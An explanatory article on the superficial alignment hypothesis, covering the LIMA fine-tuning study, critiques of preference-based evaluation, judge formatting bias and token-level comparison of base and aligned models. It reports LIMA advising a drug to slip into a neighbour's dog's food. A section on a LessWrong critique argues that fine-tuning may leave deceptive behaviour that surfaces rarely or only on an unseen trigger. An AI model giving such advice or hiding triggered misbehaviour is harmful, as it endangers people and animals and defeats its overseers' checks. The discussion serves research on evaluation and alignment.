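# The superficial alignment hypothesis: does alignment change a language model's style but not its knowledge?

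## What the hypothesis claims

Companies build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. They first train a model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of it, and then train it further, usually on far less data, to behave as a helpful assistant. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in the first stage, and the second stage determines only the form of its answers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta AI and three universities, proposed the idea under this name. "Alignment" here means the second stage of training, but in AI safety it means the whole problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

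### From text prediction to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

P(response | prompt) = P(token₁ | prompt) × P(token₂ | prompt, token₁) × …

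In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same response. In sampling, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, often after discarding all but the most likely candidates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that any randomness comes from this step, because the network itself always computes the same probabilities for the same input. Greedy decoding can hide likely alternatives, since it never picks the second-ranked token, even one with a probability of 40%.

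During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. The result is a base model. All later training is called post-training. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, continues the same procedure on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants.

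Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not require example answers for the language model to copy. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct.

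RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a rule-based check doesn't have this limitation, so developers using RLVR can drop the penalty and let the model move further from its base.

The usual measure of such movement is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens:

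D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Yes" and "Well". A base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the aligned model made from it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the aligned model from the base is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Swapping the two models changes the result to about 0.31, and identical distributions would give zero. Greedy decoding would choose "Yes" in both cases, so two models can differ in their probabilities and still produce the same text.

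A prompt can do some of what training does. If it contains a few solved examples of a task, a large model will often follow the same pattern, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model given the question "What is the capital of Micronesia?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Nauru?" This is a reasonable prediction, since one question follows another in a quiz or a school worksheet, but it doesn't answer the question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models typically repeat the question, invent further questions, give background to the question, or answer it incoherently or unhelpfully. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the base model GPT-3, when asked to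 explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might drift to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing "text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, the version OpenAI had tuned with RLHF, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

It may take very little to get a pretrained model to answer a question. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, put "Q:" before each question and "A:" after it, because otherwise a pretrained model continues the question.

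Base models also differ in how often they answer questions. Liu and colleagues gave six of them 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while the Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developors had pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers. If so, the division between pretraining and post-training depends partly on where developers put their data. A developer who moves assistant-style text into pretraining makes it truer that the model learned its behaviour there. In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the researcher Nathan Lambert counts the high-quality web text that developers add at the end of pretraining as part of post-training.

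### The definition and its forerunners

Zhou and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that it learns from alignment which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it responds to people. Pretraining text contains forum quarrels, exam papers, encyclopaedia entries and some patient replies to people's questions. A base model spreads its probability over all these formats, and alignment concentrates it on the patient replies.

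Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely about style, it should be possible to "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of examples", and they tested this with a thousand. In their introduction, they wrote more cautiously that alignment "can be a simple process" that exposes what the model already has, which allows for cases where the process is not simple.

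OpenAI had said something similar in January 2022. It suggested that one way to think of RLHF is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. That small share makes large additions unlikely, but it doesn't show what the extra training added.

Zhou and colleagues credit the corollary to *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which shares an author, Omer Levy, with their own paper. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned models of four sizes, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on twelve tasks, using 32 to 2,048 examples. Extra examples made almost no difference on open questions, where the model must supply a fact from memory. The 800-million-parameter model scored 12.0% on the trivia set TriviaQA after 32 examples and 10.7% after 2,048. On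 SQuAD 2, where the question comes with a passage to search, the same model rose from 39.4 to 78.9. Deleting the options from multiple-choice questions also removed most of the benefit of extra examples, so the pattern was not an accident of the datasets.

They explained the pattern with the example of Micronesia's capital, Palikir. A model can answer an open question about it only if it has seen that fact. If the question offers Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir as choices, the model can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the others. They conjectured that a model can learn a strategy such as elimination from a few hundred examples, but cannot learn new facts that way unless the test repeats the training questions. The experiments used at most 2,048 examples, so they don't show what fine-tuning on a much larger scale could teach.

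### Three claims under one name

Later writers have packed several statements into the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, usefully separate them:

- **Knowledge:** a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining.
- **Abilities:** post-training is largely about style and adds no new abilities.
- **Saturation:** a small number of examples brings performance on a task to its ceiling.

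Their wording is stronger than the original in two places. It changes "almost entirely" to "entirely", and tuning a model "sufficiently" to saturating its performance. Other paraphrases omit part of the hypothesis. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as the view that alignment "primarily alters output style rather than core capabilities", which leaves out knowledge.

One of these claims can hold when another fails, as the figures from Kirstain and colleagues show. More examples did not add to the 800-million-parameter model's knowledge of trivia, which fits the knowledge claim. But its score on SQuAD 2 was still rising between 512 and 2,048 examples, so the saturation claim failed. Practice at using a passage improved the score without supplying new facts about the world. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis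 via Task Complexity*, object on the same grounds to critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert, who count slow saturation as evidence against the hypothesis. A very high score may require a lot of extra information even when a good score requires little, so their own definition, which is based on program length, includes a target score.

A small training set does not by itself prove that the model learned nothing from it, since one example may be enough to teach one new fact. Small sets are persuasive evidence because the tuned model can do a much wider range of things than the few examples cover.

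### Words without definitions

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", and much of the disagreement does depend on what these terms mean.

Whether a model "knows" a fact depends on whether knowledge means information that some prompt can recover or information that the model uses when it is relevant. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large, a Google model without assistant training, whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Under greedy decoding, it wrongly answered "odd". When they forced a different first token, it wrote that Cage was born in 1964, an even year. The date was in the weights, but the direct question did not elicit it.

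"Capability" is also ambiguous, because it can depend on how often a model must succeed. If a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If training then raises the success rate from 5% to 90%, someone who counts any success as an ability will say the training added nothing, while a user who asks once will see a model that has learned to solve the problem. Making a model reliably do what it could already do within a practical number of attempts is called elicitation. In Interconnects, Lambert concedes that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining. That may be a sensible working assumption, but using it to judge evidence would make the hypothesis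 almost impossible to refute.

The format of a prompt can affect whether a model answers correctly, as well as how its answer looks. Liu and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question. The average fell to 0.0% when they wrapped the same questions in a description of an assistant that thinks before it answers, with tags around the thinking and the answer. The weights were identical, so the format accounted for the whole difference.

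### Are written steps a format or an ability?

Most of the later disputes concern one kind of format, in which the model writes out its calculation before giving an answer. In one example problem, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, so the correct total is $64. Wang and Zhou found that PaLM-2 Large, decoded greedily, answered $60 without showing any calculation. They then tried starting the response with each of several less likely first tokens and decoding greedily from there. One of these starts led the model to write out the calculation and reach $64.

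They turned this into a method: try ten different first tokens, then favour the answers with the largest gap in probability between the model's top two tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2% without further training. The fine-tuned version of the same model scored 67.8%, though the comparison somewhat favours the base model, which gets ten attempts at each question. Sampling ten responses in the ordinary way and taking a majority vote reached only 40.6%, because the model nearly always began with a direct answer.

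Writing out reasoning steps seems to be a format that the base model could already produce and that fine-tuning mostly made the default. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) supports this, since a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to get a sufficiently large model to write such steps.

But unlike a greeting or a bulleted list, the steps are also part of the calculation. A transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token. When it writes an intermediate result, it can continue the calculation from that result on the next token. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that write intermediate tokens are strictly more powerful than those that do not. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves, given standard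 conjectures in complexity theory, that the steps let transformers solve problems they otherwise could not, whose parts must be solved one after another. These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training will find those weights, or that a short sum about glasses needs the extra steps.

So writing the steps is more than style, and in this case post-training did not create it. But Wang and Zhou note that such steps appear less often in the base model's output on complex, highly artificial tasks, where worked examples in the prompt seem to teach the method as well as elicit it.

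### What the two readings predict

The hypothesis leads to different expectations depending on what "format" means. The word can refer narrowly to tone, layout and stock phrases, or broadly to any way of responding that the base model can already produce, such as writing out steps. On the broad reading, post-training makes the useful ways of responding reliable.

| Test | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
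|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples | An assistant as good as any made from the same base model | A fluent assistant that may still be weak on problems with many steps |
| Comparing base and aligned models token by token | Differences fall on greetings, connectives and disclaimers | Some differences fall where a line of reasoning starts or turns, and change the answer |
| Prompting a base model without training it | The prompt matches post-training on every task | The prompt falls short where the base model seldom follows the right procedure |
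| Retraining only the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities | Nearly all the gains return | Tone and layout return, but much of the reasoning may not |
| Adding more fine-tuning examples | Scores level off once the layout is right | Scores go on rising after that |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Small gains, from tidier answers | Large gains on the first attempt, and few when the base model gets many attempts |

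Both readings predict that fine-tuning will be a poor way to teach facts absent from the pretraining text. If a model learned such facts easily through fine-tuning and used them well, the knowledge claim would be hard to defend under any definition of format. The abilities claim would also fail if reinforcement learning produced models that regularly solved problems the base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

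## Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a small set of examples is enough to align a language model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, about 750,000 tokens, without any reinforcement learning. They called the result LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment".

### How they made LIMA

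Three quarters of the examples came from the web. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400, half from science and technology sites and half from sites on subjects such as cooking and travel. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 more examples themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The wikiHow articles are long, averaging 1,811 tokens, so they make up nearly half of the text.

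LIMA aimed for varied prompts with responses in a single style. The researchers kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10 and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They dropped answers that used the first person or referred to other answers, and removed links and images but kept lists and code. They changed the opening "This article" in wikiHow articles to "The following answer". They chose the Reddit pieces by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. They wrote their own examples in an even tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Early experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model. The researchers guessed that it helps the model reason in steps, which would mean that the format affected more than the appearance of the answers.

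Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples. That comes to about 470 updates of the weights. Developers usually decide when to stop by measuring perplexity on text they have kept out of training:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity normally means that the model is memorising its training examples. LIMA's perplexity rose, but so did the grades ChatGPT gave LIMA's answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose a version by hand instead of by perplexity. They used 50 extra prompts to pick one from between the fifth and tenth epochs, so the thousand examples were not quite the only human guidance the model received.

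### What people thought of the answers

A second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from the Reddit forum AskReddit. The two groups of authors had talked to each other a good deal, and Zhou and colleagues admit that this influenced the prompts.

Crowd workers compared responses from LIMA and another model to the same prompt. They preferred LIMA's response or said that neither was significantly better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. GPT-4 gave similar judgments when it replaced the crowd workers, and it preferred LIMA's response to its own in 19% of cases.

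LIMA, tuned on a thousand carefully chosen examples, also did better than Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples with machine-written responses. This is the most useful comparison for the hypothesis because it is the only one in which both models have the same base, though Alpaca's examples were also of lower quality than LIMA's. GPT-4 may have beaten LIMA because of its pretraining, its post-training or both, and the study can't separate them. Zhou and colleagues did not tune LLaMA 65B with RLHF or on a very large set of good examples, so we don't know how much better the same base model could have become with more post-training.

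The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 as excellent and 19 as acceptable, and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of these prompts resembled something in the training set, at least in format, so they put together 20 that did not. On those, 9 answers were excellent, 7 acceptable and 4 failures. One prompt asked for a stand-up routine mocking an electricity company in the style of the comedian George Carlin, and LIMA wrote a passable one. The samples are tiny, but results like this are better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison with GPT-4, because nothing in the thousand examples could have taught the model who Carlin was or how he talked.

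LIMA's training set contained no conversations. In ten live chats, the model could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned a new version from the base model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Adding six examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with set headings, similarly enabled the model to write a marketing plan with the sections a user asked for, although it had seen no marketing plan in fine-tuning.

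Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining, but fine-tuning on the original thousand examples had not brought it out. "A rather small set" seems to mean a few examples for each broad kind of behaviour, and a general assistant needs many kinds of behaviour.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned the smaller LLaMA 7B on different sets of examples. They used at least 2,000 examples because training on 1,000 was less stable for a model of this size. ChatGPT then graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

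Training on Stack Exchange gave better results than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the prompts, though they concede that the two sites differ in other ways. Training on filtered Stack Exchange answers led to grades 0.5 points higher than training on unfiltered ones. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not improve the grades.

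The grading instructions make these results harder to interpret. A response earns a 6 if it is clear, detailed and easy to follow because it uses "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", while an equally relevant and insightful response that is badly organised gets a 5. The filter had also selected for long, impersonal answers. The half-point difference may therefore reflect better content, or it may partly reflect the layout and length that ChatGPT was instructed to reward. The flat result for quantity is hard to interpret for the same reason. Because the step from 5 to 6 depends on formatting, scores will change little once the model has learned to use headings, even if its answers are becoming more accurate. The extra examples also came from a single source, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding new kinds of task.

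### The critique on LessWrong

The LessWrong post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* called the paper misleading, objecting mainly that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks. Users want to know whether a chatbot can write working code or pass a medical exam, and preference votes on 300 prompts are a poor measure of that.

The post also objected to the headline figures, which add ties to wins. A tie meant only that the judge found neither response significantly better. With the outcomes separated, the human study looks less flattering:

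| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

GPT-4 beat LIMA more than three times as often as it lost. The post estimates how often LIMA would win if judges had to choose, assuming that a judge's preference follows a bell curve and that ties fall in a band around zero. By this estimate, LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 34% with Claude, 45% with Bard, 54% with DaVinci003 and 64% with Alpaca. LIMA's 9-point lead over DaVinci003 is also statistically weak, because the margin of error with 300 prompts is about 10 points either way.

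Zhou and colleagues also trained LIMA for safety by including 13 prompts with some harmful content, paired with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug and began to give guidelines for using it. Zhou and colleagues had written most of the test prompts themselves and did not give the sensitive ones to any other model, so the 80% has no baseline. With only 30 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

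The post also argued that a small fine-tuning set cannot make a model reliable. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on good answers makes the model more likely to imitate writers who would have given those answers, but these include deceptive writers who behave well most of the time.

Suppose training weights the two kinds of writer by how well each predicts the data. If the bad writer misbehaves at random in 1% of responses, the chance that it would produce 1,000 good responses in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the examples all but rule it out. If it misbehaves in 0.1% of responses, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the examples barely count against it. Removing rarer behaviour takes more examples, and if the writer misbehaves only after a trigger that never appears in the data, no number of good examples will help.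 That version of the argument applies equally to a million examples, so it is an objection to fine-tuning on good answers alone. The post's author thought that RLHF could in theory avoid the problem, because it trains the model to increase a score rather than to predict text. Real training doesn't weight writers this neatly, and the author called this part of the case an idiosyncratic opinion.

Several commenters disagreed with the post. One thought human evaluation was generally better than benchmarks, which may contain flawed questions or have leaked into training data. The same commenter pointed out that GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so winning any comparisons against it was notable. Another said that alignment training was very unlikely to raise scores on general knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. If so, omitting them was less of a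 fault, but the commenter was assuming something close to the hypothesis itself.

A third commenter objected that the hypothesis does not imply that tuning eliminates bad responses. The author replied that the corollary does imply "sufficient" tuning, then conceded that Zhou and colleagues had never defined the word and might be satisfied with 80% safe responses. The two sides seem to disagree over how reliable a model must be to count as sufficiently tuned. LIMA is decent evidence that a thousand examples give a model the general manner of an assistant, but poor evidence that they make it dependable. Zhou and colleagues said that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could produce a weak response.

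### Why a preference can reward style

Someone comparing two open-ended answers can quickly see which is more fluent, better organised and more confident. Checking whether the answers are true takes longer and may need expertise. If fine-tuning improves the visible qualities without changing accuracy, the model will still win more preference votes.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a cheap open model could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The largest training set had about 150 million tokens, 200 times as many as LIMA's. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which.

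The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues were also impressed until they ran benchmarks. The imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU, programming problems and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions fell from 20 to 15 after the training, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

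The imitation models did resemble ChatGPT more closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did 81% of the time. A second sample from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time, so there was little room left to improve. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, about two methods of reinforcement learning, the imitation model's answer had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, like ChatGPT's, but all of its content was wrong.

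Gudibande and colleagues' results support the hypothesis but weaken the main evidence for it. They concluded that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities, and found that moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. But they also showed that crowd workers could judge a model nearly equal to ChatGPT because its style had changed, and LIMA's main results depend on the same kind of judgment. Their conclusion holds only for broad imitation, since training the 13B model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised its score on that benchmark from 20 to 27.

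Replacing people with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which produces headings, bold type and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

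That human sample is too small to show that people are immune, and other evidence suggests they are not. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as models. In tests of spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a bias towards longer responses of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in models. Zhou and colleagues were reassured that crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, but judges who prefer the same layout will also agree.

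### The same budget spent on mathematics

Raghavendra and colleagues compared preference with accuracy. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand examples from the task they would test. GPT-4o then compared the answers using LIMA's instructions for judges.

| Test | Measure | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
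| | Comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| | Comparisons won | 20% | 57% |

The two accuracy figures imply that only the maths-tuned model was right on at least 31.8% of the mathematics problems, yet GPT-4o preferred that model's answer on just 0.24% of them. When only one answer was right, GPT-4o nearly always chose the wrong one or found no significant difference between the two.

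The answers' notation may explain this. The maths-tuned model had learned the format of its training set: a sub-question, two asterisks, a terse calculation, and the final number after a row of hash signs. LIMA's instructions ask the judge to imagine having "a super-intelligent AI assistant" and to say which answer is better, but not to check the arithmetic. A preference for markdown probably isn't the cause, since GPT-4o was the least biased of the judges that Soumik tested.

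On the multi-hop questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model. These questions need two facts in sequence, such as who played a certain film character and which government post she held. The task-tuned model wrote out its steps in ordinary words, which may be why it lost no votes for presentation. The test had only 100 questions, but it shows that preference votes don't always favour the chattier model. The votes can still be badly wrong about accuracy, and there is no way to tell when from the votes alone.

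Both copies started from the same base model and were tuned on a thousand examples each, but the maths-tuned copy got three times as many problems right as the copy tuned on general examples. This suggests that the general examples did not bring out everything the base model could do, which counts against the narrow reading, that the base model lacks only the right tone and layout. The result fits the wide reading better, since the maths examples demonstrated a way of working that LIMA's mostly did not, and accuracy kept rising as more of them were added.

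Raghavendra and colleagues may have trained too little on LIMA's examples, since they made only three passes through the data, while LIMA's training made 15. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, tuned Llama-2 7B on LIMA's examples under 16 combinations of settings and found three passes much worse than 15. But the maths-tuned copy also had three passes, so the comparison was even in that respect. Undertraining also can't explain why the judge preferred the less accurate model.

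### How small a general set can be

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that a small set of examples can produce good results, but they cast doubt on how much the careful curation contributed. In *LIMIT*, Jha and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on sets of 1,000 to 60,000 examples. Between 1,000 and 6,000 were enough for good results on both conventional benchmarks and evaluations judged by a model. This answers part of the LessWrong complaint, since the finding no longer depends on preferences alone.

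Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in a much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters. For three of the base models, they compared training sets of 1,000 and 20,000 examples, and the larger sets had no consistent advantage across tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. But LIMA's examples brought no substantial gains over samples of the same size from Alpaca or from UltraChat, another collection of machine-written conversations. The best predictor of improvement was how low the training text's perplexity was for the base model. This is roughly what we would expect if fine-tuning selects among things the model can already write.

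Moon and colleagues give another reason to doubt that LIMA's examples are special. They compared LIMA's examples with the thousand longest responses in Alpaca, which can be selected without judging quality. Which set gave better results depended on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. Under the best settings they found, the long Alpaca responses were arguably better. GPT-4o was again the judge, and Soumik found it roughly neutral about length, so a bias toward long answers may not explain the result.

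Developers have instead used far more data than LIMA. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, post-training used 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for Olmo 3, two families of openly documented models. That is 50,000 to 60,000 times as much text as LIMA used, though still under 1% of the text used in the first stage of each model's pretraining. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses 9.01 million examples for supervised fine-tuning alone.

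Much of this data has little to do with conversational manner. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 examples in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or about 14% of the total. Another 227,579 teach the model to use tools, 186,345 concern Python algorithms and 136,833 train it to follow precise instructions. A chatbot in early 2023 had to answer questions politely, but developers now also expect a model to call software, write programs and act as an agent over many steps. LIMA has almost no examples of these tasks. Small reasoning datasets such as LIMO and s1 belong to this later, more specialised work.

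The size of these sets doesn't prove that developers need every example, because a company that can generate examples cheaply has little reason to find out how few would do. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much careful selection can reduce the number needed, choosing examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Many published methods for finding a small, good subset did worse than picking at random. Their best method picks examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to those of a few samples from the target task. With 10,000 examples chosen this way for each task, Llama-2 7B averaged 50.5 over seven tests, against 40.7 with 10,000 random ones. On GSM8K, the score rose from 17.4 to 33.9.

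Repeating a small set of examples is not a safe substitute for using a larger set. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), new examples kept improving the model's predictions, while further passes through old ones did not. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on a test of following exact instructions before this training, 0.73 after two passes through a set of customer-support examples, and 0.34 after eight. LIMA's 15 passes may have suited a raw base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, but repetition can weaken that ability in a model that already has it.

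## Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Preference votes compare whole answers, so they can't show which parts of an answer post-training changed. To find those parts, Lin and colleagues had an aligned model write a response and checked at each position whether the base model would have chosen the same token.

### How the comparison works

The procedure needs a base model and an aligned model made from it:

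1. Give the aligned model a prompt and let it write a response by greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the response, give the base model the same prompt and everything the aligned model has written so far.
3. Sort the base model's possible next tokens by probability, and find the rank of the token that the aligned model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

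For example, when asked who created Superman, a Llama-2 chat model credited Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". At the word "artists", the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. Given the same preceding words, the base model gave "writers" 58%, the fragment "cre" (as in "creators") 16% and "artists" 13%. The position is marginal because "artists" ranked third for the base model. Either word would have been true, since Siegel wrote the stories and Shuster drew them.

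The two models get different prompts. The chat model's prompt includes its usual instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content, while the base model's prompt has only the headings "Query" and "Answer". Some of the differences between the models may therefore come from the instructions rather than the training. The headings also cue the base model to produce an answer.

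### Which tokens shifted

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. They put the shifted share at 5% to 7% across three pairs of models, and a later version of their paper gives the exact figures:

| Aligned model | Base model | Post-training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
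|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-7b | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-7b | Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Mistral-7b | Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The tokens that shifted most often were openers such as "Thank" and "Hello", connectives such as "However" and "Additionally", and words of refusal or apology such as "cannot" and "sorry". "Rem" also shifted often, because the chat models often end with a reminder that begins "Remember". All three lists include the marker that ends a response, so the models also learned when to stop.

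Words that carry facts mostly did not shift. When Lin and colleagues asked for the smallest breed of dog, the chat model answered "Chihuahua", which was also the base model's first choice at that position. The same was true of most of the details about the dog's weight and length. The base model could write the answer fluently if the response opened with "Thank you for asking! The". Lin and colleagues concluded that both models draw on the same knowledge from pretraining and that a suitable opening is enough to bring it out, so they tried replacing alignment training with a prompt.

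This is good evidence for the knowledge claim. If the chat model had learned the size of a Chihuahua in post-training, the base model would probably have ranked the right figures low, even when given the start of the answer.

The token-by-token comparison is weaker evidence that only style changed. The lists of shifted tokens show which ones shifted most often, and a particular fact may come up only once in 1,000 answers. If post-training had changed a few hundred facts, each in a different answer, "However" and "Thank" would still top the lists. Lin and colleagues also count refusals as style, though 200 of their 1,000 prompts are meant to draw out harmful answers. When someone asks for dangerous instructions, the word "cannot" can determine whether they get them. Once the response contains "I cannot", the base model will probably continue the refusal, so most of the remaining tokens will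 count as unshifted, even if the base model would have complied had it written its own opening.

The differences shrank as responses went on. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the KL divergence between the models fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose to almost 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's token had an average rank better than 5 among the base model's predictions. Lin and colleagues took this as further evidence that alignment is superficial. But by the hundredth token, the base model has 99 tokens of the aligned model's writing to imitate, so in-context learning would make the two models converge even if the training had changed the model a great deal.

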